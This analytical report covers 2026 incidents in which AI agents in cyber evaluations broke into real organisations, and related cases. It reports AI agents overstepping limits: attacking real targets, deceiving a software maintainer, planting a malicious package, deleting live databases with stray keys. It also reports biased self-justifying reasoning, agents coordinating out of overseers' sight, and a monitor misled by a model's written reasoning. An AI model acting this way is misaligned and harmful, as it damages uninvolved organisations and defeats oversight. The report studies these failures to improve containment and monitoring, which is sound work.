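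Irregular traces the public disclosures to one faulty scenario with an unlucky company name, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The open connection was therefore the more general fault, and a better name would have prevented only some of the attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Anthropic cases as a supply-chain problem in evaluations. One supplier's mistake affected four leading developers, and it might have lasted longer if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted Anthropic to look.

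### AISI's deliberate internet access

UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions that AI agents took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, during cyber tests. AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a real attacker. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

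Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI's prompt identified the networks to attack and several systems to avoid, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain what the agents could use the internet for. Mistakes in some prompts also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted systems. These mistakes can't fully explain the breaches, since agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

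Of AISI's runs, 8% went out of bounds, nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. AISI's agents had a working connection, a hard challenge and sometimes a faulty prompt, and over a third of the runs used Mythos 5. The test conditions probably explain the gap at least as much as the models do.

Of these incidents, AISI's had the fastest response. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time, so the behaviour had lasted three days by then.

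### What the models made of real targets

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had ruled out internet access, and the models had written that the systems they found were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The internal research model eventually decided that its target was real, and stopped.

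In its September assessment, Anthropic took back much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

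Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The internal model kept attacking in most of the restarts, so its original decision to stop looks like luck. Google's statement that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases is therefore weak evidence of what Gemini would usually do. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

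Some of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without mistaking it for a simulation. One wrote that attacking it was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another had doubts but accepted a go-ahead on the message board as authorisation, although it came from a fellow agent. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The most detailed study of this behaviour, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines Mythos 5's attack on the software project in AISI's test. The researchers went back to the moment before the model submitted its harmful code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of memory. The researchers produced such a summary and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer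 was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5's answers more often than not described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%). The explicit prohibition prevented far more attacks than the evidence that the victim was real, but not all of them.

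Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though, when asked about the same circumstances, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and actions clearly differed in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked with the full set of additions, but it also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part because it was too aware of the simulation.

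Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. When models did argue that the maintainer wasn't real, their arguments were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have supported both conclusions.

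They also built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity challenge and an unrelated project that the model could attack. Several other models also attacked the project, so the behaviour isn't limited to Mythos 5 or to one transcript.

All these experiments share the weakness that they are simulations, so a model that says so is correct and its attack harms nobody. In Anthropic's own recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such results as important evidence anyway. That seems right, at least for models like Mythos 5, which also said its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet.

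### Flawed tests, stubborn behaviour or missing monitors

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* collected three expert explanations of the incidents. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the role of the people who designed the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She argued that talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions that made the attacks possible. Her explanation best fits Irregular's cases, where the instructions were false and the connection was a mistake, but it also fits OpenAI's impossible tasks. It does less to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds much less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's test, or why agents went out of bounds when they had a permitted solution.

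Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo thinks the behaviour is persistent, because agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this. The number of companies is weaker evidence than it seems, since the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all happened in environments with the same fault. The replay study is better evidence for Hobbhahn's view, as are later discoveries outside hacking tests, which the software developer Willison (2026) has tracked. OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange messages during what seems to have been a web research exercise, and Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

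The behaviour can change, however. In Anthropic's recreation, its newer models attacked less often. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in its public products. Explaining such a result requires both Mitchell's point about test conditions and Hobbhahn's point about the models.

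Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the cases as one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out, while Irregular's environments were open by accident and AISI's by choice. Martin said the cases shared a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." This is the most useful explanation for testers, who can add a monitor next week but can't retrain the model. But OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June, and people looked into it and let the test continue, so that test also needed a rule about when to stop.

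### What internet access adds, and how to limit it

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) explains why it is hard to decide whether to give a model internet access during a test. A model with access can look up known flaws, so testers learn whether it can use them but not whether it can discover new ones. Without access, the test may not resemble the real threat.

Containment also helps keep test scores valid, because a model with an open connection can attack the wrong target. When Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company, its success didn't measure whether it could solve the intended challenge. Irregular says the real target lacked common protections and would have been easy for most leading models.

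AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, which doesn't require full internet access. Testers can put the tools in the sandbox beforehand or allow downloads only from approved sources. AISI already had such fine-grained controls in other tests and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Restricted access can also fail, as it did at OpenAI, where the limited connection was a shared service that all the agents could reach. OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment. Its new design assumes that an agent may take over any single service or machine, so several independent controls must fail before the agent gets out. For the riskiest tests, giving each run its own set of tools is probably safer than using a shared set, because agents then have no shared way out or place to leave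 messages.

Setting clear limits in the instructions takes little effort. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had explained which systems were in scope, and the effect of "DO NOT ATTACK" on Mythos 5 supports this view. But OpenAI's agents recognised that they were out of bounds and continued, so instructions can't replace a technical barrier.

Agents also need tasks that they can solve, or an acceptable way to give up. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. AISI now checks that the intended route works, and OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. Dropping every unsolved task isn't practical, because the hardest tasks distinguish the strongest models, and nobody may know in advance whether those tasks have a solution. Giving agents a way to stop is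 therefore the better remedy for tests like ExploitGym.

Long runs create a similar conflict. Letting a model reason at length reveals abilities that a short run would miss, but it also made OpenAI's agents more likely to join the message board. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The tests that reveal the most about a model's hacking ability therefore most need containment.

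### Why live monitoring is hard

Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 goes out of bounds, which is about the upper limit that Irregular gives for its incidents. A monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million runs, the results would be:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad runs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are right, which is about 1%. In general,

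share of alerts that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f),

where b is the share of bad runs, c the share of those that the monitor catches and f its rate of false alarms. For half of the alerts to be right, this monitor could raise a false alarm in only about 1 in 10,500 harmless runs. That is difficult in a hacking test, where the permitted behaviour consists largely of attacks.

A small team could still check the alerts from a single test in a few days, since 5,000 runs would produce about 50. But nearly all of them would be false, and staff who dismiss 50 alerts in a row may also dismiss a real one.

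False alarms become a bigger problem when a monitor has to act during the run. Irregular's incidents usually began hundreds of turns in, so a live monitor must judge each step. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 95% of 300-step runs.

Anthropic's wider search is a real example of the same problem. The company first scanned about 481 million transcripts, from training as well as tests, for signs of internet access, and flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Spending one minute on each would take a person about 153,000 hours, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

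A second monitor can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it checked every alert in the example with the same error rates, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct. But monitors that read the same reasoning may make the same mistakes. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on its three main incidents, and it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Network traffic is better evidence in this respect because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its actions. AISI's alert, for example, came from data leaving a test machine.

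Containment can make monitoring much easier. If a test environment should have no outside connection, any contact with an outside system is a fault, and a simple program can detect it without judging the agent's intentions. If testers allow general internet access, the monitor must distinguish a permitted download from the start of an attack.

Cyber tests cannot simply rely on the safeguards used on public models, because these classifiers also block the hacking that the tests are supposed to measure. However, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI says its own would have flagged what its agents did in ExploitGym.

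OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging but probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. The company now also expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have put more pressure on the on-call staff to stop the 27 June run.

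The monitor also has to be out of the agents' reach. When the agents separately attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Whether haste was to blame

The best evidence that testing was rushed is Irregular's usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check every connection, search for matching company names and read long transcripts. Irregular also says that its new protocols must meet "the constraints of the testing process", so its customers' deadlines may not have changed much.

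However, Irregular attributes the name to human oversight, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company blames a deadline. Anthropic's incidents ran from January to at least April, and the fault came to light only in July. A rush before one launch can't explain why nobody checked the connection for months. A constant series of short tests might explain it, if staff never had time to recheck the environment, but there is no direct evidence of that.

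OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it found that agents had taken over the shared service. That looks hasty in hindsight, and a longer review might have uncovered the message board. But the leaders in charge lacked information that their colleagues had, and the model that did most of the damage was not being prepared for release. General pressure to develop models quickly may have contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that it did.

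AISI is a useful comparison because it had an incident too, even though it sells no models and has no competitor to beat. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The models improved faster than AISI reassessed the risk, which can happen even at a careful public body that is not rushing to release a product.

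More testing time would have prevented these attacks only if testers had spent some of it checking the environment. If an environment has an open connection, a longer test gives the model more runs in which to find it. The checks that would have helped most, such as trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, should come before the first run and may take only minutes.

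## How testing quality reaches other organisations: technical failure and cyber attack

A fault that a developer's tests miss can reach another organisation through an ordinary update or through an agent allowed to work on that organisation's systems. Attackers may also use a model against a company that has never bought an AI product. Testing itself can cause damage before a product exists, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Better testing would have cheaply prevented some of these losses but would have done little to prevent others.

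### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

A well-documented example of a badly tested update comes from CrowdStrike, which sells Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules, and millions of Windows devices crashed, as The Hacker News (2024) reported.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When a rule required the 21st input, the program read past the end of its list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so this error crashed the whole computer.

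The mismatch dated from February but had caused no trouble, because every earlier rule of this type, including the ones in CrowdStrike's tests, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike had run a fixed set of 12 automated test cases on every supported version of Windows, then a stress test, and had released several such rules to customers without a problem. None of those rules needed the 21st value, so their success was almost no evidence that a rule that did need it would work.

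One of the two rules released on 19 July had no wildcard in that position. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the rule because its developers had also built the program to expect 21 inputs. Nobody ran the new rule in the real program before release. Running it on a single computer would very probably have crashed that computer, whereas another month of the same 12 test cases would have found nothing.

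CrowdStrike also sent the rule to all customers at once. It now releases new rules to larger and larger groups of customers, lets customers choose when and where to install them, and tests every input without using a wildcard. A staged release would have confined the crashes to the first group, though it would not have removed the fault. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again ten days after the faulty rule was sent.

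### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers thought something was wrong with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, so the company had a warning that CrowdStrike lacked. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

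OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the new version of the model. The automated tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the model based on the automated and A/B test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

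The A/B test was probably a less independent check than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests include the same kind of rating among their measures. A model that has learned to please the users who rate it will tend to do well when more users rate it. The expert testers used a different standard, which was a good reason to give their doubts more weight.

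OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that combining them caused the problem.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI was sure that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers far more easily than repair crashed computers. But a staged release would have helped only if the first stage had lasted longer than the few days the fault took to become clear.

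OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a company whose staff used ChatGPT for advice had no particular reason to recheck the answers that week. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measured results look good. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 suggests that behaviour now counts for more in its launch decisions.

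### Agents with real permissions

An AI agent can act on its own mistake, while a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if somebody follows it. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Replit's chief executive responded.

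The deletion of a company's live database in April 2026 is a more useful case because both the customer and the cloud provider published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when a credential failed. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the backups seemed to have been deleted too.

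The car-rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect a car. The companies had not chosen the agent and may not have known that PocketOS used one.

Crane blamed Railway for allowing the deletion without confirmation, and the industry for connecting agents to live systems before making it safe to do so. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the project's settings and was using what Crane called the best model on sale.

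Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request carried a valid key, so Railway's system carried it out as it would have for any other program. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. The key also gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered keys with narrower access, though Abdelwahab concedes that it hadn't made this option obvious.

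The two accounts agree on what happened and differ mainly on who should have prevented it. The backups had only appeared to be gone, and Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to its programming interface as well.

Anthropic or Cursor could have measured how often the agent uses a key it finds by chance. That would have been useful, but even a very low rate produces some deletions among millions of coding sessions. Railway could almost certainly have found the fault in its own system by deleting a test volume through each route and trying to restore it. PocketOS could have searched its staging machine for keys to the live system. Both checks would have been quick, and neither required special knowledge of AI.

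### Amazon and the word "error"

A dispute at Amazon shows how hard it can be to agree on whether AI caused a failure. In December 2025 Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, broke down in one region. The Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, cited four people familiar with the incident, who described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

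Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said someone had given a role too much access, which could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with a person typing commands. The company also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that it now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

Both explanations can be true. The role made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done it, but an agent may be more likely than an engineer to rebuild a whole environment to fix a small problem. If so, permissions that were safe enough for the engineer are too broad for the agent. Amazon could test this by giving agents and engineers the same faults to repair in a copy of the system.

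The argument resumed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. In a second reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that AI did not cause that incident. Outsiders can't determine what role AI played without the records of the changes.

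### Attackers with a released model

If a developer underestimates a model's hacking ability, it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Attackers also get help the developer meant to withhold if it overestimates the safeguards. Either way, others are likely to suffer most of the damage.

Tracing a real attack back to such a mistake is difficult. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the break-in of July 2026 and had AI agents analyse all of them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or one with openly available weights. It learned the answer because OpenAI got in touch. A criminal would not have come forward, so public evidence about misuse depends heavily on what developers find in their own logs and choose to publish.

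Developers therefore have to judge the danger beforehand, partly by testing models in cyber ranges. Ranges without active defenders, such as AISI's, may make a model look more dangerous than it is.

But a range can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. It contains only the weaknesses its designers put there, while the internet has many that people left by mistake. OpenAI reports that one of its agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. A model that fails on a well-built range might still succeed outside it, because it might never need to break through comparable defences.

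Real attackers can also choose among many targets. In one incident, Anthropic found that its research model had scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. If a model could break into only 1 organisation in 200, an attacker who used it against 1,000 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of getting into at least one. A model's failure against a strong network is therefore little evidence that the weakest organisations are safe from it.

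A test range without active defenders can also be realistic. It was a fair model for the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact, which had not noticed that its models had been in their systems. Hugging Face did notice, but the agents still went from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, at a weekend. It would help if testers ran the same attack with and without defenders and reported how long it took, because defenders who respond only after the weekend may be too late.

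Safeguards can also fail by obstructing the victim. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the filters blocked its requests because the requests were full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

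A developer could find this problem before release by including logs from past attacks among its harmless test requests. Fixing it is harder because an attacker can claim to be investigating an attack. Giving vetted security teams wider access, as OpenAI did with Astra, is probably better than loosening the filters for everyone, as long as the teams apply before they need it.

Limiting a model to trusted users creates a different weakness. Members of a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member reportedly had credentials through work for an outside contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and Anthropic found no sign that its own systems were affected. Even a perfect test of the model's filters would not have revealed this weakness, which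 lay in a supplier's account.

Better testing of one model also can't prevent an attack that would have gone ahead with another. An attacker can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission and without going through filters on the developer's servers. Catching a misjudged model before release helps most when that model is well ahead of the alternatives, and helps less as they catch up.

### What the test incidents cost

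The organisations that AI models broke into during tests lost mainly secrets and staff time. In the case Anthropic considers its most serious, a company had the same name as an invented target. Claude took credentials from the company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In the Mythos 5 case, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, where it was available for about an hour. A security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware, ran the code. The model collected the scanner's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. The company had no connection with the test and was only doing its normal work.

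The damage at Hugging Face was much wider. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for services including its internal messaging. They also took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity.

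The same access could have caused far greater losses. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, which other organisations build on. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical report, as saying the agents made every destructive request to its cloud services in a mode that only simulates the action. An attacker who wanted to do harm would have sent the requests without that setting.

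The attack also involved other organisations. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models used four accounts on four public services. One agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a password, and used it as a base. Modal's own platform was not breached, and Hugging Face corrected its report to make that clear.

Closed connections and live monitoring would have prevented most of this. Faster detection would also have reduced the harm from whatever got through, because a victim can replace a stolen password only once it knows about the theft. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Anthropic notified its first three victims on 27 July. The earliest of those break-ins dated from April, so at least one organisation had gone three months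 or more without knowing about it.

### Putting a price on a missed fault

A simple formula can help to compare these cases:

expected yearly loss = serious faults per year × chance that tests miss each one × loss when one gets through.

As an invented example, suppose a supplier's updates contain two serious faults a year and its tests miss 10% of them, so one reaches customers every five years on average. Each of its 1,000 customers loses $300,000 when that happens. The expected loss is 2 × 0.1 × $300,000, or $60,000 per customer per year.

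A staged release adds another factor, the share of customers that the fault reaches. If the supplier starts with 2% of customers and notices four faults out of five before going further, the average share is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 100%, or 21.6%. A customer can also reduce its own loss, for example by keeping a backup that it knows how to restore:

| Invented case | Missed faults per year | Average share of customers hit | Loss per customer hit | Expected yearly loss per customer |
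|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 100% | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Tests miss 5% instead of 10% | 0.1 | 100% | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Staged release | 0.2 | 21.6% | $300,000 | $12,960 |
| Customers keep a tested backup | 0.2 | 100% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| All three | 0.1 | 21.6% | $50,000 | $1,080 |

Staged release works well in this example because the hypothetical fault is easy to notice, like a crash. If the first customers noticed only one fault in five, the average share would be 80.4% and the expected loss would be $48,240. Sycophancy and silent data theft are closer to these hard-to-notice faults, so better testing before release matters more for them, and backups don't help against theft either.

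The formula also shows why a supplier may test too little. Suppose a missed fault costs the supplier itself $2 million, and halving the miss rate would cost $1 million a year. The supplier would save only $200,000 a year, so it would lose money on the better tests. Its customers would together save $30 million. They could each pay an extra $1,000 a year for the tests and be far better off, but only if they could check that the supplier ran them.

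Average losses do not show that these failures hit many customers at once. In the starting case, nothing happens in most years, and then all 1,000 customers lose $300,000 each at the same time. Each customer's loss could be higher than if the failures came one by one, because customers would be competing for the same engineers and their own suppliers might be down too.

Ordinary faults turn up by chance, but an attacker looks for weaknesses that the tests missed and, once one works, uses it repeatedly. A 1% gap in a model's safeguards can therefore lead to much more than 1% of the harm that the model would do without safeguards.

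### What an organisation can do for itself

An organisation that buys an AI product can't repeat the developer's tests, but it can test the product on its own work, which the developer can't do. It can test an agent in a copy of its systems that contains realistic files, including old mistakes. Staff can leave a harmless decoy key in an unrelated file and see whether the agent uses it. They can also break something in the copy on purpose and see how drastic the agent's repair is.

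Such a trial will catch common failures but miss rare ones. After 300 clean runs, an agent could still fail in 1% of its tasks, or once every two days on average if it does 50 tasks a day. The trial also applies only to the version tested, and a supplier may change a model without much notice, as the GPT-4o update showed. It makes sense to keep a short set of test tasks and rerun them after each update.

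Limits on permissions are more dependable because they work no matter how rarely the agent goes wrong. At PocketOS, the agent had been given written rules, and Railway's website delayed deletions. Neither helped, because the agent had a key that bypassed the website. The key itself has to be limited to the project and environment that the task requires. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of accounts used by software rather than people.

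Having a person approve every action would be safer still, but it would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent, and people who approve hundreds of harmless steps stop reading them. It is better to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Abdelwahab advises designers to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

Recovery requires a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach and that somebody has restored at least once. PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept separate copies for disasters. Crane didn't know about these copies when trying to rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

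Organisations can also release in stages, whatever their supplier does. A company can give a new agent to one team first, or install an update on a few computers a day before the rest. Security updates are harder to stage, because each day of delay leaves a known weakness open. CrowdStrike's customers can now choose whether to delay updates, and a hospital might reasonably choose differently for its office computers and those in its operating theatres.

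Organisations still need ordinary security, which also protects those that use no AI. Claude got into its victims' systems through weak passwords, pages that required no login, and SQL injection, a decades-old method of slipping commands into a database through a web form. Fixing these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attacks even though the tests were badly contained. At Hugging Face, serious alerts now reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The company also advises others to choose, before an attack happens, a model they can run themselves, in case commercial models refuse to help.

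Small firms will find some of these measures difficult. A second reviewer or a full copy of its systems costs a small company like PocketOS proportionally far more than it costs Amazon. Access keys with narrow permissions and a separate backup are the cheapest of these measures and would have helped PocketOS most.

### Counting the incidents

Counts of AI incidents are growing, but they are a poor guide to how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. A more basic limitation is that the count doesn't account for how many tasks agents performed. The danger would be far greater if the 188 cases came from a million tasks than if they came from a hundred billion.

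Early reports can also stay on record after later facts contradict them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. In a later case, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work, but a copy may still be found.

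Other errors make the counts too low. Companies have little reason to publicise a failure that no customer noticed, and they can't report one they haven't noticed themselves. A database that relied on victims' reports would have missed the break-ins at the first two organisations Anthropic reached. Classification can raise or lower the total. Amazon's December interruption would count as an AI incident on the Financial Times' account, but Amazon described it as a mistake with permissions.

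The 2026 test incidents are an equally uncertain sample. After the first two companies reported theirs, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Several more followed, mostly because developers had begun to look, so the timing of the reports reflects when developers searched more than when the problem began.

None of these counts isolates the effect of testing. Cyera and the OECD record failures but don't compare well-tested products with badly tested ones in similar use. That comparison would also be hard to interpret, because a developer that tests carefully may also write better software, and customers may trust its agents with riskier work. A convincing study would give some customers a version of a product that had been fixed to pass an extra set of tests, give others the unfixed version, and compare failures per million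 tasks. Few customers would agree to use the unfixed version if the tests had found a serious fault.

The case for better testing therefore depends on reconstructing individual failures. This works well for the CrowdStrike fault, which one identifiable test would have caught. It works less well for the PocketOS deletion, because testing the model would have given only a probability of failure, and worst for attacks by unknown people using unknown models.

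## Arrangements meant to protect testing from competition

If only one developer lengthens its tests, its rivals can release first, so a rule that applies to all developers protects testing best. As of December 2026, no rule guarantees testers a minimum amount of time at every leading developer. Several people have proposed one, and some companies have voluntarily adopted weaker arrangements.

### Waiting periods

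If a company can't use a model before a fixed date, it gains nothing by finishing the tests early. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) contains the most detailed version of this idea. A company would send an auditor each checkpoint's hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. For a set number of days, the company could then use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing and further training. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those involving long tasks or many agents, take longer to find.

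The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

The hash ties the test to the version the company will use. A repaired model has a different hash, so the ten-day wait starts again. This protects time for retesting, which a fixed launch date tends to squeeze out, but it could discourage small repairs. A developer that finds a minor fault on day nine must either leave it in or wait another ten days. The proposal mentions counting from any "sufficiently similar" checkpoint instead, but somebody would then have to decide which checkpoints qualify.

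The penalty for wrongly claiming that a model isn't covered has not been decided, and the developer makes that claim first. A hash proves which file the company registered but not that staff left it alone, so the auditor would also need records of what ran on the company's computers. A company could also let the waiting period pass without doing much testing.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a longer wait as part of an outline for a US law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the wait would last 60 to 90 days. The wait is mainly meant to slow the process in which AI models build their successors. It would apply only to the leading companies, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'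 on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

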